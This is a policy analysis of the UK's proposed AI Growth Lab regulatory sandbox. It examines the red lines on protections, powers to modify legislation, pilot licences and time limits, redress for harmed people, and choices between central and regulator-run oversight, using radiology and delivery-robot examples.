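# The UK AI Growth Lab: proposed safeguards, red lines and powers to modify legislation

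## What the AI Growth Lab is and why it needs new law

The AI Growth Lab (the Lab) is a proposed UK government scheme in which firms would test AI products in live markets, under supervision, while specified legal requirements were temporarily changed or suspended for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) called for evidence on the proposal in October 2025, and ministers have since promised the necessary powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill (the Bill). As of early December 2026, those powers do not exist. The only version of the Lab that has opened is an advisory one for legal services, which does not change the law.

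The Lab is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited setting in which firms test products with real customers or users. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, started the trend in 2016 with a sandbox for financial technology, and other governments have since announced or set up their own for AI. The Lab would go further than most British sandboxes because it would cover the whole economy instead of one regulator's sector and could change the law. It concerns the use of AI products and is separate from proposals to regulate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems). The UK has no legislative framework for those models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

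### Rules for people and for finished products

DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the call for evidence that set out the idea, identified two faults in existing rules. Some are based on the assumption that a person will do the work, and others on the assumption that a product won't change after it reaches the market.

The department's fullest example of the first fault comes from radiology. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations protect patients from unnecessary X-rays and CT scans. For every exposure, a trained professional must decide that the expected benefit outweighs the risk from the radiation. DSIT says the Regulations create three accountable roles that only identifiable, registered healthcare professionals can fill. Their work includes interpreting and reporting on the scan. Software can flag a suspicious patch or draft a report, but it cannot hold a professional registration,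 so a human must take responsibility for the result, however accurate the software is. Shipping law has much the same fault, because legislators wrote it for vessels with a master and crew on board.

The radiology example reflects a real shortage of radiologists. In its briefing notes to the King's Speech of May 2026, the UK government said that nearly 750,000 imaging cases in the past year had waited more than four weeks for a report, up 31 per cent on the year before. Demand for imaging is growing by about 7 per cent a year, and the government expects the radiology workforce to grow by only about 3.9 per cent. The notes also cite research in which AI did better than 78 to 90 per cent of radiologists on certain prediction tasks. That result does not show how patients fare when no radiologist checks the output. A hospital can already run a model alongside a radiologist and compare their answers,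 but it cannot lawfully rely on the model's report alone. A pilot, which is a supervised test of one product inside a sandbox, would let it try this.

The second fault matters most for medical devices. A manufacturer must show that a device is acceptably safe and performs consistently for its intended purpose, which is harder when the device is software that its developer keeps improving. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is working on this problem in its AI Airlock, a testing scheme whose second phase includes TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. The agency and the developers want to work out how often a firm can update such a model without endangering patients or facing too much paperwork.

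DSIT's other material makes a weaker case for new law. On planning, the department accepted that a human must take the decision and suggested that AI might help with environmental impact assessments, but it named no rule that forbids such help. It also reported that 60 per cent of businesses answering a recent call for evidence saw regulation as a barrier to AI adoption. Firms with a complaint are the most likely to respond, and the figure does not show which rules affected which firms. I would put more weight on specific provisions that block specific products, but the government has so far published only a short list of those.

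### Guidance within the law, or changes to it

In an advisory sandbox, regulators give guidance but the law stays the same. A firm learns how existing rules apply to its product, and the regulator learns about the product. DSIT acknowledged that most UK sandboxes are advisory. Regulators can normally advise firms as part of their existing functions, so the government needed no new Act to open the legal services scheme. The scheme began taking applications on 3 August 2026 through the UK government's page *Advisory AI Growth Lab legal services* (2026).

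In a statutory sandbox, the government changes or disapplies legal requirements for the participants. Disapplying a requirement exempts a given person or activity from it without repealing it, so everyone outside the sandbox must still obey it. The terms can be confusing because the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a short guide for businesses, uses "regulatory sandbox" only for the statutory kind.

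Ministers cannot run a statutory sandbox on their own authority, because the Bill of Rights 1689 made it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws without the consent of Parliament. A regulator's promise not to enforce a requirement would not be enough either, since the requirement would still be law and an injured customer who had a right to sue could still do so.

How ministers can change a requirement depends on whether it is in primary or secondary legislation. Primary legislation means Acts of Parliament, which both Houses debate and can amend line by line. Secondary legislation is law that ministers make under a power in an Act, usually as a statutory instrument. Parliament can accept or reject an instrument but almost never amend it. The radiology rules are secondary legislation. The government changed them in 2024 to allow for AI that assists a professional, and with a suitable power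 it could change them again. The ban on driving carriages along the pavement, which leaves the legal position of delivery robots unclear, is in primary legislation, the Highway Act 1835. Ministers can change an Act by statutory instrument only if Parliament has given them a power to do so, which lawyers call a Henry VIII power.

Ministers can sometimes amend rules by ordinary means, but DSIT wants a Lab partly because such reforms usually take years. An ordinary amendment also normally applies to everyone from the day it takes effect, so officials have to judge it safe before anyone has worked under it. A statutory sandbox would let a few supervised firms work under the change first, giving officials evidence of its effects. The UK has no general power to do this across sectors, and ministers want the Bill to create one. The MHRA's existing fast routes for new treatments and devices, for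 example, operate within current legislation, which the UK government says limits the agency's support for novel products even when it uses every flexibility it has.

This seems to me a reasonable argument for some new power, but the evidence that such a power would bring economic benefits is weaker. DSIT cited the FCA's Innovate programme to show that sandboxes which modify statute bring "exceptional economic returns". Firms in that programme reached the market 40 per cent faster than firms going through standard authorisation. But the FCA can waive only some of its own rules, not an Act of Parliament. It also chooses which firms to admit, and those firms might have moved faster anyway. The 40 per cent figure is better evidence for close attention from a regulator than for modifying legislation.

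DSIT proposed that the Lab should apply to reserved areas of regulation, where only the Westminster Parliament legislates, and said it would work with the devolved governments on other areas. Planning is devolved, so the department's planning example would need those governments' cooperation outside England.

### From a line in a plan to an announced bill

The Lab grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which included a commitment to regulatory sandboxes and similar schemes. DSIT issued its call for evidence on 21 October 2025 and later extended the closing date from 2 January 2026 to 7 January.

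Much in that document was still undecided. DSIT said it intended to have red lines, meaning laws or types of protection that the sandbox power could never modify. But it was still asking who should run the Lab and was only "considering" a power to make successful changes permanent.

In her March 2026 Mais Lecture, an annual address on economic policy, then Chancellor Rachel Reeves announced that the government would legislate for the Lab. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed this in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. In the lecture, Reeves also set out an aim of making the UK the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, according to the trade body techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026).

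The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's legislative programme, turned the announcement into a named bill. The next day the Leader of the House of Commons included it in the list of bills for the session in a written statement (UK Parliament, 2026). DSIT had asked about AI and raised other technologies only as a possibility, but the UK government now proposed powers for the whole economy, with medicines, autonomous ships and defence technology among the likely uses. It also stated that it intended to take the power to make successful changes permanent, which had earlier been only an option. AI had become one use among several, and in the notes the government wrote only of "exploring" AI sandboxes. The commitment was firmer by July, when officials wrote in the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) that the new powers "will enable" the Lab.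 Because the proposed powers are now broader, the bill may have to be drafted so that a single set of safeguards works for both a radiology model and a crewless ship.

Ministers have announced the Bill and listed it for the session, but the available evidence suggests they have not yet introduced it. Some accounts wrongly said they had done so in June 2026. The July progress report still described the Bill as "upcoming", and the UK government's guidance for businesses of 8 July said it "will seek" the powers. On 7 September John Healey, by then Chancellor, committed the government to having the powers ready to deploy in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). The latest evidence of the Bill's stage is Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026), which still described it as "proposed" on 25 November.

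Healey's date is for the powers, and the first pilots could start much later. The UK government's July guidance gives an indicative sequence for each sandbox: officials identify a legal barrier, the government legislates for that sandbox, businesses apply, and the parties agree the scope and safeguards before testing begins. All of this happens after Parliament passes the Bill, so a firm that hopes to run an unsupervised radiology model in 2027 probably can't count on being able to do so.

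### A new department and an unpublished summary

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, which designed the Lab, in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) sets out how its functions were redistributed across other departments, including the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

The Lab appears to have moved to BIST. In September HM Treasury described the Bill as the business department's. A month earlier that department had announced the first group of places in the advisory Lab, according to MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026). Neither is a formal notice of transfer, and *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 11 September that ministers admitted parts of the old department had not yet been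 reassigned. Ownership of the Bill is clear enough, but it is less clear what has happened to the AI expertise that DSIT had meant to lend to regulators with gaps in their skills. The quality of supervision would depend on that expertise.

DSIT promised to publish a summary of all the responses to its call for evidence on the government's website, with a list of the organisations that had replied. Answering a May 2026 parliamentary question about whether the department planned to publish a response, Narayan said on 5 June that the evidence would inform further policy and the choice of priority areas, but he did not commit to publishing anything. Neither the July guidance nor the September announcement mentions a summary, and DSIT has probably not published one.

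Without it, nobody outside government can tell how many respondents wanted each protection exempted from the power, or whether regulators and businesses disagreed. Respondents may not be consulted again. On the day Healey promised the powers for 2027, HM Treasury announced that ministers had been told public consultations are not always required.

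## Which protections could not be relaxed

Parliament has not yet created the sandbox power, so no law protects anything from it, and the government has only stated what it intends. In the main text of its October 2025 call for evidence, DSIT said its red lines would include five types of protection. Ministers and officials have described the protections several times since, usually in different words, including in the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the briefing notes on the government's planned bills.

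| Date and source | Protections named | Difference from the first version |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, DSIT, main text | Consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections, intellectual property rights | |
| October 2025, DSIT, question 15 | Human rights, consumer rights and redress mechanisms, workers' protection, intellectual property rights | Omits safety, adds redress |
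| 31 October 2025, Narayan, written answer | Consumer safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections, intellectual property rights | Mentions only consumer safety, and no other consumer protections |
| May 2026, Prime Minister's Office | Consumers, workers, human rights | Omits safety and intellectual property |
| July 2026, UK government guidance | None | Promises only "maintaining standards and protections" |

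An omission from a briefing does not prove a change of policy. Narayan introduced his list with "such as" and the Prime Minister's Office introduced its own with "including", so both were giving examples. The shift from "safety provisions" to "consumer safety provisions" within ten days may just be loose drafting.

The government appears to have changed the kind of protection it promises. In 2025 DSIT proposed that certain rules could never be modified. In 2026 the Prime Minister's Office promised "strict safeguards, including protections for consumers, workers and human rights", and neither its notes on the Bill nor the July guidance used the term "red line". A red line would prevent any change to the consumer law it covered, whereas a safeguard could allow the change on a condition such as compulsory insurance for the pilot. Ministers appear not to have published the Bill's clauses, which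 would show which kind of protection they intend.

### What "never" would mean

DSIT proposed that legislation would name both the regulations that ministers could modify and those they never could (the red lines). Many laws would be on neither list, and whether ministers could modify them would depend on how the Act framed the power. If ministers could change only the laws on the first list, equality law, for example, would be protected unless Parliament listed it. If they had a general power to change legislation that hinders innovation, they could use it on any such law outside the red lines.

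The department's 2025 text described modifications to "specified sectoral regulations", which suggests the narrower design. The UK government's July guidance reads more like a general power, covering "legislation that is acting as a blocker to innovation and growth". Under a general power, omissions from the list of red lines would matter much more.

Under either design, a ban on ever relaxing certain protections can bind only ministers. Parliament cannot bind its successors, so a later Act could shorten or abolish the list. The list would still be worth having, because a court could quash a statutory instrument that crossed a red line as exceeding the minister's power under the Act. To relax a listed protection, the government would then have to take a bill through both Houses and defend it in public. The protection would be much weaker if the Act also let ministers edit the list by statutory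 instrument, and DSIT did not say whether the Act would allow this.

In Question 15, the department proposed that protected rules could never be modified "during a pilot". It did not say whether the same limit would apply to the separate power to make successful changes permanent. Presumably it should, but this would have to be written into the Act.

Human rights would have some protection even without a red line. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect in UK law to most of the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, and ministers normally act unlawfully if they make secondary legislation that breaches one of them. Courts must first try to interpret the legislation in a way that is compatible with those rights. If that is not possible, they can quash it or refuse to apply it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2019 housing benefit case. The exception is where the parent Act leaves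 ministers no way to comply, but an Act that merely allowed ministers to modify rules would not normally do that.

Convention rights are narrower than the phrase "fundamental rights" might suggest, and they exclude most consumer and employment rights. Some, including the right to private life, permit interference that is lawful and proportionate, so a sandbox could weaken privacy rules without breaching the Convention. The Human Rights Act is also an ordinary Act of Parliament, so a broad Henry VIII power could in principle extend to it. Courts would be reluctant to interpret general wording that way, but naming the Act as a red line would remove the doubt.

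### Radiology and the safety line

DSIT's own example is the hardest case for the red lines. The department suggested a pilot that would modify the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations so that AI could work without a registered professional being responsible for the result. These regulations exist to protect patients, so they are safety provisions in any ordinary sense. The pilot could go ahead only if "safety provisions" in the red line means something narrower than every rule that protects somebody's safety.

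Most of the other uses ministers have in mind raise the same problem. In September HM Treasury listed new medical treatments, delivery robots, defence technologies and autonomous vessels. Rules on approving medicines protect patients, rules requiring a crew aboard ships help prevent collisions, and the ban on driving carriages along the pavement protects pedestrians. With a broad red line around safety, the Bill could change little in any of these areas.

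Separating the parts of the radiation Regulations could narrow the red line. Before a scan, a professional decides whether to expose the patient to radiation. Reading the image afterwards adds no radiation, whoever does it. A pilot could therefore let a model report on images on its own, while a professional still justified every exposure. This split, which DSIT did not propose, would keep the Regulations' protection against radiation intact. It would not by itself make the pilot safe, because a missed tumour can do far more harm than an unnecessary X-ray.

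Safety is also an argument for the pilot. The Prime Minister's Office cited evidence that every four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10 per cent. If scans wait a month because only a radiologist may report on them, the rule may be causing deaths. But the figure is for delays in treatment, and a late report does not always delay treatment by the same amount. Hospitals can also try to shorten the queue under existing law by using AI to assist radiologists.

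Public opinion seems to favour keeping a person involved. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found broad support for AI that improves care, but only with strong safety standards, human oversight and transparency about its use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reported that the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October. The government also committed to exploring staged authorisation, in which the NHS would use a promising tool early, under close supervision, while evidence is gathered. Staged authorisation would affect when a device may go into use but would not by itself change who must take responsibility for a scan, so an autonomous radiology pilot would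 still need a change to the Regulations.

On 26 March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, to confirm that safety obligations would be among the red lines that can never be modified (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She replied that the powers "would operate with robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety", almost the same wording DSIT had used in October.

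Lloyd did not agree to the promise Russell wanted, which would have kept safety rules in place. Under her own promise, a minister could replace a safety rule with a different check. She could hardly have agreed to Russell's version without ruling out one of her own department's ideas, the radiology example.

### Statutes, rights or outcomes

Parliament could define the red lines by listing statutes or, as DSIT did, by protecting types of rights. It could also require an outcome, for example that patients in a pilot are no less safe than they would otherwise be.

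Responsible AI UK (2026), a network of researchers, listed the statutes it wanted to protect, including the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act 2010, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. It argued for firm lines largely because members of the public would bear the risk of using these products while safeguards were weaker. It noted that DSIT had given them no role in designing or running the sandbox. If a pilot harmed them, public trust would suffer too.

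A list of statutes provides certainty, because a firm, a trade union or a judge can check whether a law is on it. But protections are spread across the statute book, and any list will miss some. The network's list omits both the radiation Regulations and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

Responsible AI UK also struggled to keep to a fixed list of statutes. Its list included the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, but it said regulators might usefully test changes to them because it is unclear how the idea of a "safe product" applies to AI. It would allow such tests only where any harm was reversible, and would not relax safety standards where harm might be irreversible, as in robotics. It also considered rules that require a human to do a task good candidates for testing, provided that AI can match human performance and the Lab can stop the pilot immediately. The radiology pilot,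 the government's main example, could meet those conditions, but a missed cancer can cause irreversible harm, so the network's principles give reasons both for and against the pilot.

Protecting types of right avoids the need for a complete list and would cover statutes that Parliament has not yet passed. But it leaves a lot of room for dispute over what is protected. Crewing rules protect seafarers as well as other ships, so a trial of a crewless vessel might count as a change to workers' protections. Which? (2025), the consumer association, pointed out that some consumer rights and routes to redress vary between sectors, and that regulators have no consistent definition of a vulnerable consumer. "Consumer protections" could therefore mean several things for a single product used across sectors. Ministers would decide such questions first, but a court might overrule them after a firm had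 started testing.

An outcome test suits a sandbox best because it lets a firm replace one protection with another that works better. The "necessary protection" test in the UK's Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 is similar. But an outcome test requires someone to decide in advance that an untested arrangement will be no less safe, even though the pilot is meant to find that out.

The test also needs a baseline. A model that misses more tumours than a radiologist may still be safer than leaving a scan unread for five weeks, and one that does better on average may do worse for one group of patients. Ministers who want a pilot to succeed should not choose the comparison, so an independent regulator would have to apply the test.

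Safety seems to need some kind of outcome test if the announced uses are to go ahead. Protecting named statutes makes more sense for rights that none of those uses seems to require ministers to modify. Ruling out changes to the Equality Act, for instance, would restrict the Lab very little.

### Equality, data protection and the environment

DSIT's list names none of these. "Fundamental rights" might include equality and privacy, but the department did not define the phrase.

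Which? and Responsible AI UK both wanted protection against discrimination added. The Human Rights Act is not enough, because the Convention's ban on discrimination applies only where another Convention right is involved. The Equality Act applies much more widely, to employers, landlords, shops and public services. Responsible AI UK noted that respondents to a Bank of England and FCA paper on AI had asked for more clarity about what bias and fairness mean under the Equality Act. Firms have a legitimate complaint about this, but regulators can meet it with guidance, so no firm needs an exemption.

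Respondents disagreed more sharply about data protection. Which? wanted it on the list of protections that could not be relaxed. Responsible AI UK would protect the principles of data protection law, such as fairness and limits on reusing data, but would consider streamlining some procedures. It also argued that firms often misunderstand the law. Many treat truly anonymised data as if the law covered it, which it does not. An advisory sandbox would be enough where the barrier is a misunderstanding.

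In *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the AI Growth Lab*, Webster (2026) took a different view, describing data protection as an area "where flexibility can be taken". His main example was live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The police have no dedicated legal framework for using it and rely heavily on common law. He warned that trials may conflict directly with human rights legislation. The Lab could provide a regulated setting in which the police would have to consider ethics and human rights from the start and tell the public what they were testing. He called human rights "sacrosanct" in policing. Since police forces already use the technology, supervised tests on published terms could well be an improvement.

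But the problem Webster describes is mostly a lack of law, and disapplying existing rules would not create any. When he responded in January 2026, the government was already consulting separately on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition. The Lab could help by testing draft rules before Parliament adopts them. Which? similarly wanted the Lab to look for areas where consumers need new protections.

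The government also probably cannot relax data protection without affecting human rights. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force had breached the right to private life, because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It had also failed to assess the data protection risks properly or to take reasonable steps to check the software for bias.

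The same dependence exists at work. Workers rely on parts of data protection law to get the information they need to use their equality rights, according to *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025), the response of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation. A pilot that left the Equality Act unchanged could still defeat a discrimination claim if it stopped a rejected applicant from finding out how an algorithm had scored her. This is a strong reason to protect at least the rights of access and explanation, even if ministers want flexibility over paperwork.

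Responsible AI UK wanted no changes to environmental standards, arguing that environmental harm is irreversible. Some of it is, but ruling out changes to any environmental law could block useful tests. DSIT suggested that sandboxes might help firms that capture and reuse carbon dioxide, which face barriers because the law classes the gas as a hazardous product. The Prime Minister's Office promised not to undermine regulators' core objectives on the environment, but that promise concerned a strengthened duty on regulators to consider growth, which is a separate part of the Bill. For the sandbox power, it said more generally that safeguards would stop the power from undermining regulatory protections, and it did not mention the environment.

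### Copyright and employment law

The day after the King's Speech, Lord Sharpe of Epsom, a Conservative peer, asked how the government would maintain the UK's copyright protections, "including within the AI sandboxes" (Parallel Parliament, *King's Speech Debate*, 2026). The July guidance did not include an answer to this question.

Rights holders have good reason to press for a red line on copyright. AI developers want to train models on copyrighted work, and the government has not settled its wider policy. In the March exchange recorded on Parallel Parliament, Lloyd told peers that ministers had not yet found a solution that would address every concern. Without a red line, ministers could use a sandbox to test a copyright exception that Parliament had not agreed to.

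IFOW wanted an exception that would let the Lab inspect participants' systems. It proposed that firms should, as a condition of entry, waive any intellectual property protection that would prevent this. A firm can do so for its own software without a change in the law, but it cannot waive its suppliers' rights, and IFOW reported that 53 per cent of businesses rely exclusively on third-party AI tools. An absolute red line on intellectual property would protect novelists from unlicensed copying, but it could also help software vendors avoid scrutiny.

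The institute welcomed the proposed red line around employment law but thought the Lab might review the rules on redundancy consultation. Its case studies suggested that these rules may discourage employers from starting to redesign jobs early. Even if they do, consultation gives staff a say before they lose their jobs, and an employer testing AI that could replace them has an interest in weakening it. The Lab could study how the rules affect employers without exempting any of them.

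## Licences, time limits and oversight of pilots

Where ministers could modify a rule, people affected by a pilot would have to rely on the pilot's conditions. Parliament has not yet set any, but DSIT outlined some in its 2025 call for evidence. The UK government's July 2026 guidance lists the steps of a pilot.

### One pilot, step by step

Delivery robots that travel along the pavement are one of the uses ministers have announced. The first step is to identify the law that prevents this use, in this case the 1835 ban on driving carriages on the pavement. The government has not said who would do this, though in 2025 DSIT invited firms to nominate such laws. Red lines would be the main safeguard at this stage.

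The government then legislates for a sandbox for pavement robots. DSIT expected ministers to do this by statutory instrument, so the safeguard would be Parliament's scrutiny of that instrument.

Robot makers apply next, under entry rules specific to the sandbox, and regulators oversee eligibility. DSIT's suggested entry criteria included a benefit to consumers and the existence of a legal barrier, but none covered whether the product was safe enough to test. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS, 2026) wanted each applicant to submit an evaluation plan stating how it would measure success and manage risks such as bias.

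An admitted firm and its supervisors then agree the scope of the test and its safeguards. For a robot, these might include the streets it can use, its top speed and the size of the fleet. In its July progress report, the UK government said local leaders would control the services in their areas and national government would ensure the vehicles were safe by design. It also promised to prevent harm to disabled people, who may find it hardest to get out of a robot's way.

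The firm can now run its robots among real pedestrians. Supervisors monitor the test and can pause or stop it. Afterwards someone evaluates the evidence, the government decides whether to seek a permanent change in the law, and officials publish the findings. If the law changes, the firm can expand.

The government has not said who would evaluate the pilots. The firm would hold most of the data, and RSS warned that participants have a vested interest in relaxing the rules, which could bias the results. An evaluator independent of the firm, working to a plan fixed before the test began, would reduce that risk.

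The government also hasn't explained what happens between a successful pilot and a permanent change. When the exemption expires, the 1835 ban applies to the robots again. DSIT wanted a route to permanent reform partly to spare firms this "cliff-edge", but evaluation and legislation both take time. Extending the exemption would keep a good service running, but repeated extensions could make it permanent in practice. In *BCS’ response to the AI Growth Lab consultation*, the professional body for IT said that any flexibility should have an end date and that each pilot needs an orderly exit plan covering its data and models (Penketh, 2026).

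### What a licence would contain

DSIT proposed that each participating firm hold a licence. The statutory instrument would change the law for a sandbox, and the licence would set safeguards, monitoring and restrictions for one firm's product. The July guidance refers to an "agreement of scope and safeguards" and does not mention licences. This agreement may be a licence under a softer name, but a regulator can impose licence conditions without the firm's consent.

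The government has not said what would happen to a firm that broke its conditions. Parliament could make the exemption depend on compliance, so a robot operator that ignored its speed limit would also be breaking the 1835 ban.

Regulators would still enforce any law that had not been modified for a pilot. For example, a delivery robot's cameras record passers-by, so data protection law would still apply, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could fine the operator for a breach during the pilot.

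DSIT also said that the Lab would be able to end a pilot at any time. In July the UK government promised an "ability to pause or stop testing if risks emerge". Pausing is useful because supervisors may hesitate to close a pilot over one unexplained incident. But the July wording could be narrower than "at any time" if a firm could demand proof of a new risk before stopping.

Neither document sets a maximum length for a pilot, a limit on the number of people exposed to it, or a test for when to stop it. DSIT asked respondents how long a sandbox should last, and the July guidance promises only "defined time limits". The Bill's clauses have not been published, so the public cannot check whether they fill these gaps.

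Large drug trials often have a committee independent of the sponsor that reviews interim results against stopping rules written in advance. A pilot scheme for robots could have similar rules, such as an automatic pause after any serious injury and a limit on collisions per thousand journeys. Without such rules, the officials who approved the pilot would have to decide whether a rise in accidents was due to chance, while the firm pressed them to continue.

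Limiting how many people are exposed is harder, because small tests provide little evidence about rare harms. If robots made 1,000 journeys without a serious injury, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 per 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, assuming the journeys are independent). Ruling out a rate above 3 per 100,000 would take about 100,000 journeys without a serious injury. A sensible limit would therefore start low and rise as evidence accumulated.

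### The limits in a working statutory sandbox

The Bank of England and the FCA already run a similar scheme, the Digital Securities Sandbox, under powers from a 2023 Act. Firms in it can use new technology, including distributed ledgers, to issue, trade and settle securities such as bonds under modified rules.

A firm progresses through a series of gates. According to the Bank of England's *DSS Gate 2 webinar presentation slides*, a firm that has passed Gate 1 can only run tests without live business. Gate 2 allows live business up to fixed limits for each firm:

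| Type of security | Limit per firm at Gate 2 |
|---|---|
| UK government bonds (gilts) | £600 million |
| Corporate bonds | £900 million |
| Asset-backed securities | £600 million |
| Money market instruments | £300 million |

At Gate 3 the limits rise, but firms must meet higher standards for risk management and governance. They then prepare for full authorisation outside the sandbox.

The regulators put any modification for a particular firm in its Sandbox Approval Notice. The Bank of England publishes these notices on its *Digital Securities Sandbox Dashboard*, along with the overall capacity for certain types of asset. For the Lab, the government has so far promised only "transparency and accountability throughout".

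The sandbox will run until December 2028 unless the government extends it, according to the FCA's *Digital Securities Sandbox (DSS)*. Applications should close around March 2027 to leave time to move to a possible permanent regime.

The digital securities sandbox has progressed slowly. It opened in September 2024 and had admitted eight firms by the following April, according to MLex's *Eight firms approved for UK digital securities sandbox* (2025). HSBC's Orion platform received the first approval for live business on 13 July 2026, as Ledger Insights' *Capital markets News* reported. By then about two-fifths of the sandbox's planned life had passed. HSBC will have less than two and a half years of live operation before the end date, and later entrants will have less. The Lab could avoid this by starting each firm's time limit on its first day of live testing.

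Its limits would need more adaptation. The Bank set them to protect financial stability, and a cap of £600 million does little for an individual investor who loses money. The Lab could cap the number of robots or scans, but it would also need rules on how serious a harm any one person could be exposed to.

### What a harmed person could claim

DSIT said consumer redress under consumer protection legislation, contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) "would remain unaffected". An injured person could still go to court, but could lose the claim if it depended on a duty that ministers had disapplied.

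In a footnote, DSIT noted that financial advisers must be able to explain their recommendations, which limits their use of opaque AI models. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, private clients can sue a firm for losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules, without proving that the firm was careless. If a pilot disapplied the requirement to explain, a client who lost her savings on advice that nobody could explain would have no breach of that requirement to sue over.

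She could still sue for negligence or breach of contract, but she would usually have to show that the firm had failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the model is opaque. The firm could also point to its compliance with the licence, which a court would take into account but not treat as conclusive. A red line around consumer protections might rule out this pilot, depending on how Parliament drafted it.

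Parliament has made a similar change before. Since October 2013, most employees injured at work have still been able to sue, but they have had to prove negligence and not just a breach of health and safety regulations, which makes it harder to win.

A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may not be a consumer, because she has bought nothing. She could sue the operator for negligence. If the robot was defective, she could also sue its manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers bystanders and does not require proof of carelessness. But the manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, and this defence is more likely to succeed for newer products.

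RSS wanted the Lab to define who would be responsible for costs and failures before live testing began. The July guidance promises "clear responsibilities and protections set out upfront", but the government has not said who would pay. Parliament could make participants liable, without proof of fault, for the kind of harm that the disapplied rule was meant to prevent, and require them to insure against it. It did something similar for self-driving cars in 2018, when it made insurers compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Compulsory insurance would deter some small firms, but it seems fairer than leaving pedestrians and patients to bear the losses from an experiment they may not have known about.

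### A central Lab or labs run by regulators

DSIT proposed two ways of running the Lab. In the central model, the government would operate a single Lab with one entry point for firms, and regulators would help design and monitor pilots through an Oversight Committee. In the alternative, a lead regulator would run each sandbox and form a consortium with other regulators when a product crossed sectors.

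The central model suits products that several regulators oversee. Penketh preferred it because the government can bring regulators together, avoid duplicate schemes and negotiate access to computing power that small firms cannot afford. Kingman, a former Treasury official, and Vadera, a former minister, made a related argument in *Taming Leviathan* (October 2026). They wrote that many existing regulators struggle with disruptive business models, and proposed a statutory UK Innovation Office to oversee sandboxes in every sector.

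A central Lab would have a political conflict of interest, because ministers have promoted sandboxes as a source of growth and would be embarrassed to halt a prominent pilot. Kingman and Vadera's proposed office would not remove this conflict. It would oversee both the trials and the delivery of reforms after successful ones, so it would have a reason to judge trials successful.

Regulators know their sectors better than a Lab with a wide remit would, and RSS warned that such a Lab might overlook hazards that specialists would notice. Regulators also already have inspectors and enforcement powers, and would be enforcing the unmodified law in any case.

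But regulators have their own interests. Some may be too cautious, since the public will blame them for an injury and give them little credit for a useful product. Others may be too lenient with a firm they have admitted, because its failure would reflect badly on their judgement. The Bill may also make regulators less independent of ministers, because the government plans to use it to strengthen regulators' duty to support growth, backed by "statutory ministerial steers".

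The government has not announced a choice, and the two versions of its July guidance differ on who could change the rules. The web page describes powers for "government" to modify legislation, while the PDF also describes powers "so regulators can temporarily ease or adjust rules". The progress report mentions sandboxes run by the MHRA alongside the AI Growth Lab, so a mixture is the most likely outcome.

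Either model could work if someone other than the operator could stop a pilot and judge its results. DSIT's Oversight Committee would not meet this condition, because its members would review pilots they had helped to design. In its call for evidence, the department also offered a better option, a statutory committee that included independent experts.

Penketh supported the statutory committee and called for a public register showing each pilot's scope, safeguards and main findings, without the test details that would help firms game the process. RSS wanted a committee drawn from industry, parliamentary advisers and professional bodies, including itself, and free from the influence of international technology companies and political ideology. Industry members would bring practical knowledge, but they would have to step aside when a competitor applied. Neither Penketh nor RSS proposed giving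 the committee the power to stop a pilot, without which it could only advise.

techUK, the technology industry's trade body, was less specific. Its *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025) welcomed the proposal on the day it came out and described both models without choosing between them. techUK asked its members which safeguards would allow faster deployment and how firms should move from a sandbox to the wider market.

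### The advisory Lab for legal services

The government launched an advisory version of the Lab on 8 June 2026, starting with legal services. The ICO takes part alongside three legal regulators: the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Legal Services Board. The Solicitors Regulation Authority had lobbied to lead it, according to Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government’s first AI Growth Lab*, but the Ministry of Justice invited applications. The scheme therefore does not exactly match either of DSIT's models.

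Participants get coordinated access to the regulators. One illustration in the UK Government's *AI Growth Lab case studies* involves a firm that is developing a tool for conveyancing and family law and wants to know what it must do before training it on old client files. The firm has read each regulator's guidance but can't tell how the requirements fit together. Through the Lab, it can ask the regulators as a group.

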